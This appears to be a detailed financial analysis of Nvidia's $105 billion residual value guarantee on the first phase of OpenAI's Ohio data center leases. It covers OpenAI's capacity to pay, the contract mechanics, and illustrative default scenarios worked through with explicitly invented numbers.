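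Rent alone would be manageable in both cases. Even in the slow case, OpenAI would have $105 billion in revenue left after rent in 2032, more than twice its annualized revenue in November 2026. Electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would take another 3 to 4 percent of revenue in that case.

With the cost of chips included, this one campus would take more than half of OpenAI's revenue by 2032 if growth is slow, before OpenAI paid any staff or other suppliers. Replacing equipment every eight years instead of five would lower the share to between 44 and 54 percent. OpenAI could also leave some buildings empty, since it would probably need less computing if it had less revenue, but it would still owe rent on them.

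The estimate depends on what Nvidia's revenue forecast for the site covers. If the $150 billion to $200 billion is for the whole campus and not just the first phase, rent and chips in 2032 would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. That would be 40 to 48 percent of OpenAI's revenue in the slow case, still a very large share for one of several sites.

### The case that OpenAI can pay

OpenAI expects to fund the campus from growth in its business and capital from investors. Its revenue has grown nearly tenfold in two years, it owes rent only as buildings open, and it has raised more private capital than almost any other company.

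The phased payments are the strongest support for this argument. The first 800 megawatts would cost about $2 billion a year from 2028, or 4 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026. By the time the full rent is due, the company will have had about six years to grow. But someone has to pay for the chips around the time each building opens, so unless OpenAI finds financing, it would need most of the $150 billion to $200 billion for the first phase between 2028 and 2030.

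OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by an average of 77 percent a year to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. That is demanding, but less than half its growth rate in 2026. However, few companies have ever had revenue of $350 billion, and OpenAI is losing ground to competitors. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter, although it counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

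OpenAI's July presentation projected that it would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, when the first phase opens. OpenAI would have roughly $55 billion to $85 billion left at the end of 2027, depending on which report of its cash is right, so it would need to raise another $110 billion to $140 billion by the end of 2030.

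OpenAI could raise that amount by selling 8 to 10 percent of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 15 to 18 percent at half that valuation. Existing shareholders would dislike the larger sale, but either is possible. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed in November. OpenAI probably needs more than the July projection implies, because it has since raised its estimate of 2026 spending. If its estimates for later years have not changed, the five-year total is now higher.

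The argument holds if revenue comes close to the projections. Investors would then be financing a company with $350 billion of revenue, and the Ohio campus would be one of its ordinary expenses.

### The case that it cannot pay

Critics first cite OpenAI's losses. The company spends more than $2 for each dollar it brings in, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its operating loss grew between the second and third quarters even as revenue jumped. The losses alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because revenue grew by almost 50 percent between those quarters, while costs excluding pay in shares grew by about 24 percent. If both kept growing at those rates, revenue would overtake those costs in about a year. If revenue is flat and spending continues to rise, the loss per dollar of revenue will start to increase again.

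The overlap between contracts is a more serious problem. OpenAI's plan projects computing and infrastructure costs of $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, but revenue of only about $840 billion. That leaves no surplus to cover delays or disappointing sales. Suppliers may finance part of the costs, but they will expect OpenAI to repay them.

With slow growth, revenue over the five years would total only about $303 billion, $537 billion less than projected. OpenAI would save some money because serving fewer customers takes less computing, but it would still have to cancel, shrink or postpone contracts because no plausible share sale could cover the shortfall. If the $856 billion doesn't already include PORTS-Pike, rent there through 2030 would probably add less than $20 billion, or about 2 percent, though the chips would add far more.

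OpenAI's dependence on investors makes a bad outcome more likely, because it would need the most money when money was hardest to raise. If growth stalled, its valuation would fall, it would have to sell more of the company to raise the same amount, and lenders would charge higher interest. Suppliers that had borrowed because of their contracts with OpenAI would come under financial pressure at the same time. Signs of this appeared on December 4, when the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record as concern about OpenAI's finances grew, according to a Reuters report cited by Huxiu.

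By this argument, OpenAI cannot keep all its commitments if growth stays slow, but it might still pay its rent in Ohio. A company short of money first cuts the commitments that cost least to drop, which for OpenAI would probably be chips it has not ordered and sites where building has not begun. Leases on finished buildings full of working computers would be among the last commitments it dropped, because those computers produce the revenue. The second phase in Ohio is at greater risk because its buildings will open last and Nvidia has not agreed to guarantee them.

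Based on the evidence available in early December 2026, OpenAI can afford the first-phase rent in either case. To fill the first phase with chips while paying Oracle and its other suppliers, it needs growth to resume by about 2028. It could afford the whole campus, fully equipped, only if it became several times larger.

### Why lenders wanted another company's credit

Lenders to SB Energy cannot count on OpenAI reaching its projections. The buildings they finance take years to finish and then earn rent from one tenant for 20 years. Lenders receive only interest however profitable OpenAI becomes, but they may lose much of their money if it fails. They therefore look mainly at the bad cases, including ones worse than the slow-growth case above.

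OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, according to the Financial Times report that Dina cites. A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts. On S&P's scale, ratings from AAA down to BBB- are "investment grade" and anything lower is speculative. Many insurers and pension funds lend mostly to investment-grade borrowers, and they are among the few institutions with enough money to finance a project of this size for decades. Nvidia has a strong rating, so its guarantee lets SB Energy approach those lenders.

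If SB Energy, the developer, borrowed $100 billion for the Ohio buildings, each additional percentage point of interest would cost it $1 billion a year, about 5 percent of the full campus's rent. It would have to accept a lower profit or charge OpenAI more.

A speculative-grade rating for OpenAI would give lenders a common measure of the risk, but many would still not lend. With an investment-grade rating, OpenAI could borrow for chips at lower rates, and SB Energy could probably finance the second phase without another guarantor. Nvidia's guarantee on the first phase would end once OpenAI's rating was high enough.

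That is probably years away. Rating agencies look at whether a company's business produces enough cash to cover its obligations, and they generally include leases even when the company has little ordinary debt. OpenAI expects to burn cash through 2030, while its lease liabilities will start to grow in 2028. A successful share sale would help because OpenAI would never have to repay the cash, but an agency would also want evidence that the company could eventually pay its bills without selling more shares.

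## How Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee works

A leasing company that buys a car for $40,000 and rents it out for three years earns back only part of the price in rent. It counts on selling the car afterward for, say, $22,000. In a residual value guarantee, another company promises to cover the shortfall if the car sells for less. If the car sells for $18,000, the guarantor pays the missing $4,000, but it pays nothing if the car sells for $22,000 or more.

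Nvidia has made a similar promise about the nine first-phase buildings at PORTS-Pike. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, and a building then brings in less than its guaranteed minimum value from a new tenant or buyer, Nvidia pays SB Energy the difference, up to a total of $105 billion for all nine buildings.

The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* also compares the deal to a car lease. A guarantee on a car normally pays out at the end of the lease, but Nvidia's pays out only if the tenant defaults partway through, and it expires after 20 years regardless of what the building is worth.

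### Compared with a rent guarantee, a loan guarantee and insurance

Under the residual value guarantee, Nvidia pays only if the money recovered from a building falls below the agreed minimum. If it had guaranteed the rent, it would have to pay whenever OpenAI did not, until the lease ended or a new tenant's rent replaced OpenAI's. The difference is not absolute, because Nvidia must also cover some running costs while it decides what to do with a building.

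Nvidia's guarantee contracts are with SB Energy's landlord companies, not their lenders. Unlike a loan guarantee, they would not take effect just because SB Energy failed to repay its own loans. Lenders still benefit, because a payment from Nvidia would give the landlord money to repay them. SB Energy told investors that its ability to finance the Ohio campus depends largely on the guarantee, according to *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report.

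Nvidia's nine guarantees all depend on one tenant, so they would probably all come due together. An insurer reduces this risk by collecting premiums from many customers, most of whom are unlikely to have losses at the same time. Nvidia has disclosed no fee for the guarantees, but in return the site is to host Nvidia's equipment exclusively, with limited exceptions.

### From $250 billion to $105 billion

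In late July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion for the Ohio campus. Nvidia's shares were down 4.5 percent by late morning on July 27, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). On August 14, the Journal reported that Nvidia had cut the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion and limited it to the first phase, after investors raised concerns about the risk. Nvidia signed a $105 billion guarantee three days later. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) recounts these steps and adds that the July talks covered as much as $350 billion to finance the chips. The signed guarantee does not cover chips.

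| Date | Guarantee | Capacity covered | Amount per IT-GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July (reported) | About $250 billion | 8 IT-GW | $31 billion |
| August 14 (reported) | Less than $120 billion | 4.25 IT-GW | Less than $28 billion |
| August 17 (signed) | Up to $105 billion | 4.25 IT-GW | $24.7 billion |

*OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) links the reduction to concerns about artificial demand for chips. The guarantee covers 4.25 of the campus's 8 IT-gigawatts. A proportional share of the original $250 billion would be about $133 billion, so leaving out the second phase accounts for $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction, or about 80 percent. The other $28 billion comes from the new form of the guarantee and anything else the companies changed in the talks.

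The Next Web argues that the guarantee's new form matters more than its lower maximum, because it now covers what the buildings are worth instead of what OpenAI owes. The $28 billion reduction is only in the most Nvidia could pay, so it can't be used to test that argument. Nvidia's likely loss may have fallen much further, since a new tenant could reduce the payment to zero even if it paid somewhat less than OpenAI. Nvidia never published the terms of the July proposal, so nobody outside the talks can calculate the change in its likely loss.

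### The contracts and the costs they cover

Nvidia announced the guarantees in a Form 8-K, a report that US public companies file soon after a major event. On August 26, it filed a template of the contract with its quarterly report, the Form 10-Q for the three months to July 26 (Nvidia (2026)). In *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), the investment newsletter Universal Asset Owners had expected this filing to reveal the guaranteed minimum values and the credit rating that would end the guarantee. Nvidia left out both, along with the payment formula and most deadlines. The template therefore shows the procedure, but not enough to calculate what Nvidia would owe on a given building.

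Each of the nine leases has its own guarantee, signed by Nvidia and the company that owns the building. The landlords agreed to the leases only on the condition that Nvidia sign the guarantees.

The template also shows that the tenant's parent company has guaranteed all of the tenant's obligations. Nvidia redacted the parent's name, but it is almost certainly OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI's main operating company, which the quarterly report names as the tenant's affiliate. The landlord therefore has a claim on OpenAI itself, not only on a small subsidiary.

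The guaranteed minimum value combines data center, power and transmission costs. An affiliate of the landlord is to buy the electricity for the buildings and make a commitment to the grid company so that the necessary transmission upgrades are completed. Those contracts could leave SB Energy's companies with bills even after OpenAI had stopped paying, which probably explains why the guarantee includes power and transmission costs. The arrangement also suggests that OpenAI will pay for its electricity through the lease rather than under a separate contract with a power company.

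### What triggers a payment

Each guarantee takes effect when its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first lease to begin in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts at the end of January 2028. If OpenAI failed before then, Nvidia would not owe a shortfall payment.

In addition to commencement, the building must meet a set of "RFS Conditions" (RFS usually means "ready for service"). If OpenAI defaulted before the building met them, SB Energy would have to finish it before claiming a shortfall. The two companies could instead agree to abandon the building, which would end the guarantee. The contract also defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment", but Nvidia removed the details, so an unfinished building might still cost Nvidia money.

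After that, either of two events can trigger the guarantee:

- OpenAI's insolvency causes a default under the lease.
- OpenAI fails to pay rent or other covered costs, and the time allowed for making up the payment runs out.

In both cases, the landlord must have the right to terminate the lease and intend to do so. It can't collect from Nvidia while keeping OpenAI as a tenant on the old terms. Other breaches, such as failing to maintain the building properly, do not trigger the guarantee.

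The landlord must first notify Nvidia of a missed payment, and Nvidia may then pay on OpenAI's behalf, though it doesn't have to. Nvidia has as long to pay as OpenAI does, plus one day for each day the landlord's notice arrives late. Nvidia could use this right to prevent the lease from ending if OpenAI were only temporarily short of cash.

If neither company pays, the landlord sends Nvidia a formal notice. This starts a verification period, during which Nvidia checks whether the conditions for a claim have been met and pays certain costs. The landlord can't terminate the lease until Nvidia has had time to choose what happens next.

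### Nvidia's five choices

| Choice | What happens to the building | What Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the lease | Nvidia, or a company it names, becomes the tenant | The tenant's costs, but no shortfall payment |
| Re-let | SB Energy looks for a new tenant | Any shortfall |
| Sell | SB Energy puts the building on the market | Any shortfall |
| Let the lease end | SB Energy terminates OpenAI's lease | Not public |
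| Defer | Nvidia waits up to a year before choosing | Certain costs during the delay |

Taking over a lease would let Nvidia keep the computers running and find another customer. In its quarterly report, Nvidia already lists $20 billion of future data center leases elsewhere that it expects to reassign to other companies. But as a tenant it would owe rent for years, and it is unclear whether the $105 billion cap would limit that rent.

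According to The Next Web, SB Energy first tries to re-let the building at the same price, then tries to sell it, and collects from Nvidia only if both attempts leave a shortfall. The template instead lets Nvidia choose between re-letting and selling. Nvidia removed the detailed terms of both options, so those terms could still require an attempt at re-letting before a sale. If Nvidia chooses re-letting, SB Energy must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to find a tenant, but it does not have to succeed.

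### The shortfall payment and the cap

Nvidia wrote in the 8-K that it would pay roughly the difference between the guaranteed minimum value and the amount recovered through a new lease or a sale. For a sale, the amount recovered is the cash price minus documented transaction costs, up to a limit. The contract sets a discount rate, so the formula for a new lease probably converts future rent to its present value.

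The cap applies to what Nvidia pays after subtracting these recoveries. If every building had a guaranteed minimum of $10 billion and SB Energy recovered $6 billion on each, only the $4 billion shortfall per building would count toward the cap.

Each guarantee also has its own, lower limit. Some of the running costs Nvidia covers come on top of that limit, and a clause that Nvidia removed contains an exception. The contract still states that total liability under all the guarantees "shall not exceed $105,000,000,000," but outsiders can't check how the exception fits with that total.

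SB Energy must apply the security deposit and any debt service reserve (cash set aside for loan payments) to the running costs before asking Nvidia to cover them. While pursuing Nvidia, it must also claim on the tenant's insurance for lost rent and try to collect from the tenant's parent company. Each dollar it collects from these two sources lowers Nvidia's limit by a dollar, and it must pass on to Nvidia anything it collects after Nvidia has paid the shortfall. Nvidia must approve changes to the lease, so SB Energy and OpenAI can't increase Nvidia's exposure by agreeing on new terms.

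OpenAI has promised to "reimburse and indemnify NVIDIA for any and all amounts actually paid," though by the time Nvidia paid, OpenAI would already have failed to pay its rent. Nvidia can seek repayment only from the tenant and its parent, and Nvidia's claim ranks behind the landlord's until the landlord has received the full shortfall.

### One lease from default to payment

This invented example uses one 472 MW building. Its guaranteed minimum value starts at $11.7 billion, one-ninth of the cap, and falls evenly to zero over 20 years. OpenAI pays the estimated average rent of $1.15 billion a year for five years and then stops paying. At that point, the guaranteed minimum is $8.75 billion.

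1. OpenAI misses a monthly payment of $96 million. SB Energy notifies OpenAI and Nvidia, and neither pays within 30 days.
2. SB Energy decides to end the lease and sends Nvidia a formal notice. Nvidia takes 60 days to verify the claim. The security deposit covers the first month's rent and Nvidia pays the second, another $96 million.
3. Nvidia asks SB Energy to re-let the building. SB Energy finds a tenant that will pay $700 million a year for the remaining 15 years, 39 percent less than OpenAI paid. At a discount rate of 8 percent, that rent is worth about $6 billion today.
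4. Nvidia pays the $2.75 billion difference between $8.75 billion and $6 billion.
5. OpenAI owes Nvidia about $2.85 billion, which includes the month of rent.

The shortfall payment depends heavily on what SB Energy can recover:

| Outcome | Recovered | Nvidia's shortfall payment |
|---|---|---|
| New tenant pays OpenAI's full rent | $9.9 billion | $0 |
| New tenant pays $700 million a year | $6 billion | $2.75 billion |
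| Building sells for $4 billion after costs | $4 billion | $4.75 billion |
| No tenant or buyer | $0 | $8.75 billion |

With these figures, Nvidia would owe nothing as long as the new tenant paid at least $1.02 billion a year, 11 percent less than OpenAI. SB Energy would absorb that first part of the loss.

Waiting would usually cost Nvidia money. If it deferred its decision for a year, the guaranteed minimum would fall by about $580 million, but Nvidia might have to pay $1.15 billion to cover the rent in the meantime. Deferring would make sense only if Nvidia expected to find a much better tenant or a higher price by the end of that year.

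The real schedule, discount rate and deadlines may be quite different. An actual default would also probably affect all the open buildings at once, so SB Energy would have to find tenants for all of them in the same market.

### How large the cap is

*Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) describes the guarantee as one of Nvidia's largest infrastructure financing commitments. The $105 billion cap works out to $24.7 billion per IT-gigawatt, about 25 percent more than SB Energy's average construction budget of $19.7 billion. That budget totals about $84 billion for the whole first phase, $21 billion below the cap.

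Power and transmission probably account for much of the difference. The first phase's proportional share of the cost of the gas plants and transmission lines is about $20 billion, which would bring the total to nearly $104 billion. The close match with the cap may be a coincidence. SB Energy does not expect to own the gas plants, so the guarantee may cover payments under the electricity contract rather than the plants' construction cost.

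The cap on Nvidia's guarantee is roughly equal to the present value of all the rent OpenAI is estimated to owe for the first phase. That rent totals $208 billion over 20 years, about twice the cap, but much of it is due far in the future. At a discount rate of 8 percent, it is worth about $102 billion at commencement.

Lenders would value the guarantee partly because, at commencement, it could cover more than the entire construction budget, even if the buildings brought in nothing after a default. Nvidia can also plausibly afford to pay. It earned $118 billion in the six months to July 26, more than the cap, although about $24 billion of its pretax income came from gains on investments.

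### How the guarantee shrinks

Nvidia's exposure grows as each of the nine buildings opens, and the amount guaranteed for each building then declines over its 20-year lease. If the $105 billion cap is divided equally among the buildings, the opening of the first will expose Nvidia to about $11.7 billion.

Nvidia has not published the schedule. If the nine guarantees started at equal intervals between mid-2028 and mid-2030 and declined by equal amounts each year, the total in force would peak at about $100 billion rather than $105 billion, because the guarantees on the earlier buildings would have begun to shrink by the time the last ones started.

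By mid-2039, halfway through the leases, the total would be about $53 billion. If the amounts instead declined like the balance on a 20-year loan at 8 percent interest, which falls slowly at first, about $72 billion would remain, more than two-thirds of Nvidia's original risk.

Nvidia says its exposure declines as OpenAI makes its lease payments. The contract ties the guaranteed minimum to a schedule, so paying a month's rent does not necessarily reduce the minimum by that amount.

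### The events that end it

In the 8-K, Nvidia lists four ways for a guarantee to end:

- Twenty years pass after the lease commences.
- OpenAI terminates the lease in accordance with its terms.
- OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating.
- Another customary termination event occurs.

The second of these leaves the risk of delays with SB Energy. If SB Energy misses a construction deadline and OpenAI uses its right to leave, the guarantee on that building ends and Nvidia does not have to cover any shortfall.

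Nvidia removed the threshold for a satisfactory rating from the published terms, but investment grade would be the natural one. The published terms release Nvidia automatically once OpenAI reaches the required rating. They do not provide for the guarantee to return if OpenAI later loses that rating, so it is unclear what would happen then. SB Energy and its lenders could be without Nvidia's support if OpenAI's finances deteriorated years later.

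The "customary" events include payment of the full shortfall. OpenAI could also replace the guarantee with a bank guarantee, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) or a surety bond (a similar promise, usually from an insurer), as long as the issuer had a high enough credit rating. Three other events remain secret.

The guarantee also ends if a replacement tenant reaches the required rating, which implies that Nvidia may sometimes have to keep supporting a building after SB Energy re-lets it. The single payment in the invented example may therefore be a simplification.

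### The option on the second phase

Nvidia has an option to guarantee the second phase and can exercise it in stages, which suggests it could support some of the eight buildings without committing to all of them. It has not published a deadline for the decision or a price.

The $105 billion cap would rise with each additional guarantee. Covering the entire second phase at the same amount per IT-gigawatt would add about $93 billion, bringing the total to about $198 billion, or roughly four-fifths of the amount reported in July. Nvidia has so far guaranteed only the first phase, but it could still guarantee the second.

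If Nvidia declines, OpenAI would need another guarantor and may struggle to find one. A bank might provide a letter of credit for one building, but few banks would risk tens of billions of dollars on a single company that has no credit rating. Another large technology company is a more plausible guarantor. The Next Web reports that Google made a similar arrangement for Anthropic in July.

Nvidia can probably wait until the first buildings are open and see whether OpenAI pays its rent before deciding whether to extend its support. That makes the option valuable to Nvidia but less useful to OpenAI. Nvidia will have good reason to extend if OpenAI is doing well, but other guarantors may also be interested then. If OpenAI is struggling, Nvidia is more likely to decline, and OpenAI would have to find a replacement when few companies would want to take the risk.

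## What would happen if OpenAI stopped paying

If OpenAI stopped paying while other companies still wanted data centers, Nvidia would probably owe little, because SB Energy could find new tenants at a similar rent. If OpenAI failed during an AI industry slump, Nvidia could owe tens of billions of dollars, though probably well under the $105 billion cap. SB Energy's lenders would face the most risk if the buildings had no power or needed expensive changes, because the guarantee might not cover those losses.

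### Huang's argument

Jensen Huang set out the case for the guarantee in Nvidia's August 17 post, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. He was then the company's chief executive. He resigned in November, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, is filling in, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. Huang's argument has four steps:

1. Nvidia's systems can do many kinds of work, because developers everywhere write software for CUDA, its programming platform.
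2. Many customers can therefore use them, including cloud providers, large companies, AI developers and startups.
3. If OpenAI left the Ohio campus, one of those customers could take its place.
4. The new tenant's rent would make up most of the guaranteed minimum value, so Nvidia would have little shortfall to pay.

Huang left the fourth step implicit and gave no estimate of Nvidia's likely loss.

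The first two steps are well supported, but they concern computers, and the guarantee covers buildings. After a default, the chips would belong to OpenAI or to whoever had financed them, and the owner might take them elsewhere. If that happened, a new tenant would need its own equipment, which would cost roughly $17 billion to $22 billion per building at the prices Nvidia expects. Few companies could afford that. The site's commitment to Nvidia equipment would also exclude companies that wanted to install their own chips, unless Nvidia made an exception.

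### Evidence on demand for the site

Rental prices for AI chips were high in 2026. In May, Huang told a conference that chips Nvidia had sold four or five years earlier were "rising in price faster than good wine" (Milken Institute, 2026). Huang was promoting his own product, but independent analysts also found a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* describes a seller's market in which only a few specialized AI cloud companies still offered one-year rentals. Some wanted full payment in advance.

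The same article weakens the case for re-letting the buildings. It says that the supply of data centers had improved considerably by early 2026 and that chip production had become the main limit on growth. High chip rents may therefore reflect a shortage of chips, which would not help a landlord with an empty building. But Nvidia's post calls land, power and shell a critical constraint.

Demand can also grow while OpenAI struggles. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the fall of 2026, but Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Kress raised Nvidia's forecast of revenue growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70 percent to 75 percent.

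No one has found a new tenant for a data center of this size, because none has existed before. SB Energy could lease the campus's nine buildings separately, but even one would be large for most tenants. A default would probably come in the 2030s, when the market may be very different from what it was in 2026.

### Four cases with invented numbers

The cases below assume, as in the one-building example, that the guaranteed minimum falls evenly to zero over 20 years and that future rent is discounted at 8 percent a year. For simplicity, they also assume that all nine buildings open at once.

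SB Energy is assumed to borrow 80 percent of the $84 billion construction budget at 7 percent interest and repay it over 20 years. Rooprai and Bautzer report that the debt will probably include project finance loans and perhaps bonds. Project finance lenders rely on the income from a single project.

| Case | SB Energy loses | Lenders lose | Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fails alone | $4 billion | $0 | $0 |
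| Demand falls across the industry | $10 billion | $0 | $49 billion |
| Three buildings have no power, and the guarantee does not apply | $6 billion | $22 billion | $0 |
| Three buildings have no power, and the guarantee applies | $0 | $0 | $35 billion |
| Buildings need refitting, and Nvidia's payment ignores the cost | $25 billion | $16 billion | $0 |
| Buildings need refitting, and Nvidia's payment reflects the cost | $17 billion | $0 | $24 billion |

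SB Energy's losses are measured against the rent it expected from OpenAI, except in the power case, where they are what it spent on the buildings. The table excludes the running costs that Nvidia may have to cover after a default.

OpenAI's shareholders could lose more than everyone else combined. OpenAI recently sought to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and in a bankruptcy shareholders get money only after creditors have been repaid in full.

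### If OpenAI fails but demand stays strong

Suppose OpenAI stops paying after five years because competitors have taken its customers. The remaining 15 years of rent are worth $89 billion, the guaranteed minimum is $79 billion and SB Energy still owes its lenders $58 billion.

New tenants, perhaps the same competitors, agree to pay 5 percent less than OpenAI. Their rent is worth $84 billion, which is above the guaranteed minimum, so Nvidia has no shortfall to cover. SB Energy loses about $4 billion in rent, and its lenders lose nothing. If Nvidia had to cover three months of rent during the search for tenants, it would pay about $2.6 billion.

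If OpenAI went bankrupt, there might be no need to search for a new tenant. US bankruptcy law generally lets a bankrupt tenant transfer its lease to another company if the missed payments are made up and the new tenant can show that it will pay. A buyer of OpenAI's business could keep the computers running, and OpenAI's investors might recover part of their money.

But OpenAI is so large that its failure would weaken the market. Its existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, according to Nvidia's post. Much of that capacity would need new users at the same time as the Ohio buildings.

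### If demand falls across the industry

In this case OpenAI also fails after five years, but SB Energy finds tenants for only six of the nine buildings, and they pay half of OpenAI's rent. The new leases are worth about $30 billion. Nvidia pays the remaining $49 billion of the guaranteed minimum.

SB Energy collects $79 billion in rent and guarantee payments, $10 billion less than it expected from OpenAI, but can still repay its lenders. Nvidia's credit matters most to the lenders in this case, since they would lose about $28 billion without the guarantee.

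Nvidia would have to pay while its business was shrinking. Data centers brought in 93 percent of its revenue in the October quarter. In its July-quarter report, Nvidia listed $279 billion of commitments for supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion three months earlier. It could cancel or reschedule some of them, but a slump would leave it with many more parts than it needed.

Nvidia could probably still pay. Its operations generated $74 billion of cash in the six months to July 26, so $49 billion was about four months' worth. If a slump cut that cash flow by three-quarters, it would take 16 months to generate $49 billion. Nvidia also held $57 billion in cash and debt securities, and it could stop buying back its own shares, on which it spent $39 billion in those six months.

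### If the buildings have no power

The grid can supply only the first 800 megawatts before new power plants open. Suppose OpenAI fails when SB Energy has finished three buildings that have no electricity and has spent $28 billion on them, $22 billion of it borrowed. The buildings' guaranteed minimum value, which includes power and transmission costs, is $35 billion.

Nvidia owes a shortfall payment only if the leases have started and the buildings have met the guarantee's "RFS Conditions," which Nvidia has not published. If those conditions require a power supply, Nvidia owes no shortfall payment until SB Energy provides one. SB Energy could lose the $6 billion it invested, and its lenders could lose up to $22 billion.

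If the conditions do not require power, Nvidia could owe nearly the full $35 billion, because hardly anyone would rent or buy buildings without it. The conditions probably do require power, since a data center without electricity is hardly ready for service. Lenders will presumably want to settle this before they finance buildings that depend on the gas plants.

OpenAI's investors would lose less from the buildings themselves, because OpenAI owes no rent on leases that have not started.

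### If newer chips need a different building

Newer AI equipment tends to fit more computing into each rack, which can require more cooling, stronger floors and different electrical systems. Suppose OpenAI stops paying after ten years and each building needs a $3 billion refit before a new tenant can use it. By then, the guaranteed minimum would have fallen to about $52 billion, and SB Energy would owe its lenders $44 billion.

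The new tenants pay 20 percent less than OpenAI, so their rent is worth $56 billion. If the contract counts all of that as recovered, Nvidia pays nothing. But the refits cost SB Energy $27 billion, which leaves $29 billion to repay the $44 billion of debt. If the contract subtracts refit costs first, Nvidia pays $24 billion and the lenders recover everything.

A sale would probably produce the second result, because buyers would offer less for buildings they had to refit. The same could happen if new tenants paid for the work in exchange for lower rent. Nvidia would therefore prefer SB Energy to refit the buildings before re-letting them. The companies could disagree about whether SB Energy's duty to make reasonable efforts to re-let includes spending billions on a refit.

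Nvidia can reduce this risk because it designs the equipment the site will use. It could keep some future systems compatible with older buildings, but only if that did not make the systems less competitive.

### Whether a default and a slump would come together

The State of AI finds each step of Huang's argument plausible but objects that the whole argument depends on recovering money from new tenants after OpenAI has failed. Lower prices for AI services or a loss of investor confidence could cause OpenAI to default, and either would also make other AI companies less willing to rent data centers.

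Nvidia's expected loss depends on how likely an OpenAI default is to come during a slump. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that OpenAI defaults after five years, and that Nvidia would pay $49 billion if the default came during a slump and nothing otherwise. If a default had a one-in-five chance of coming during a slump, Nvidia's expected loss would be about $2 billion. If the chance were seven in ten, the expected loss would be about $7 billion.

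Both averages are far below $105 billion, so Huang is right about the expected loss. But Nvidia would probably end up paying either very little or tens of billions of dollars, and it would pay the larger amount when it could least afford to.

Nvidia's reply is that its exposure starts small, as the buildings open one by one, and declines over the leases. If the same slump came at different times after all nine buildings had opened, Nvidia would pay:

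| Years since the leases began | Guaranteed minimum | Nvidia's payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $105 billion | $71 billion |
| 5 | $79 billion | $49 billion |
| 10 | $52 billion | $29 billion |
| 15 | $26 billion | $12 billion |

The reply is convincing for a default before 2028, when no guarantee is in force, or in the 2040s. It is weakest around 2030, when all nine buildings should be open and little of the guarantee will have expired. OpenAI expects to spend more cash than it takes in until then, and it must also pay for the chips to fill the campus.

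### What OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia is worth

How much Nvidia would actually recover from OpenAI after paying SB Energy depends mostly on whether OpenAI was bankrupt or only late.

If OpenAI went bankrupt, Nvidia would probably be an ordinary unsecured creditor, competing with Oracle and many others for what was left. If those creditors received 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would recover about $10 billion of the $49 billion it would have paid in the slump case.

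Nvidia might recover less. US law limits a landlord's claim for damages when a bankrupt tenant's lease ends. With 15 years left, the limit would be about two and a quarter years of rent, or $23 billion for the nine buildings, plus any rent already overdue. Courts generally reject a guarantor's claim for repayment to the extent that they reject the landlord's own claim. If that rule applied, it would also limit Nvidia's claim to about $23 billion, and Nvidia would recover less than $5 billion at 20 cents on the dollar.

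The promise is worth much more after a missed payment. If OpenAI ran short of cash while waiting for a funding round, Nvidia could pay OpenAI's rent, about $860 million a month for the nine buildings. OpenAI would probably repay Nvidia in full, because it would need both the buildings and more chips. Nvidia would in effect have made a short-term loan. The main danger is that OpenAI might go bankrupt soon after repaying Nvidia, because a court can order a creditor to return payments it received in the 90 days before a bankruptcy.

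OpenAI might also want to abandon a building even though it could afford the rent. If a slump caused a $4 billion shortfall on that building, Nvidia would pay SB Energy and then collect the $4 billion from OpenAI. OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia therefore discourages OpenAI from using the guarantee as a cheap way out of a lease.

### How Nvidia and investors value the guarantee

In a note on commitments and contingencies in its July-quarter report, Nvidia gives the maximum for the PORTS-Pike guarantees as $105 billion but doesn't estimate the likely loss. The July 26 balance sheet includes no liability for the guarantees because Nvidia signed them three weeks later.

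Under US accounting rules, a company that issues a guarantee generally has to record the guarantee's fair value as a liability, even if it does not expect to pay. That value is roughly what another company would charge to take on the risk. It would be a few billion dollars with the invented averages above. An entry of that size in Nvidia's later reports would show how the company values the risk. Nvidia would have to record more if a large payment became likely.

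Nvidia already guarantees $3.5 billion of data center leases for AI cloud companies. It treats those guarantees as credit derivatives, which means it estimates their market value each quarter and reports any change as a gain or loss. It considers their value insignificant. The cloud companies have also set aside $712 million in escrow, about a fifth of the maximum loss, and the guarantees run for only five to seven years. The Ohio guarantees are 30 times as large and run for 20 years, and Nvidia has disclosed no similar escrow for them. The Ohio landlords hold security deposits of undisclosed size.

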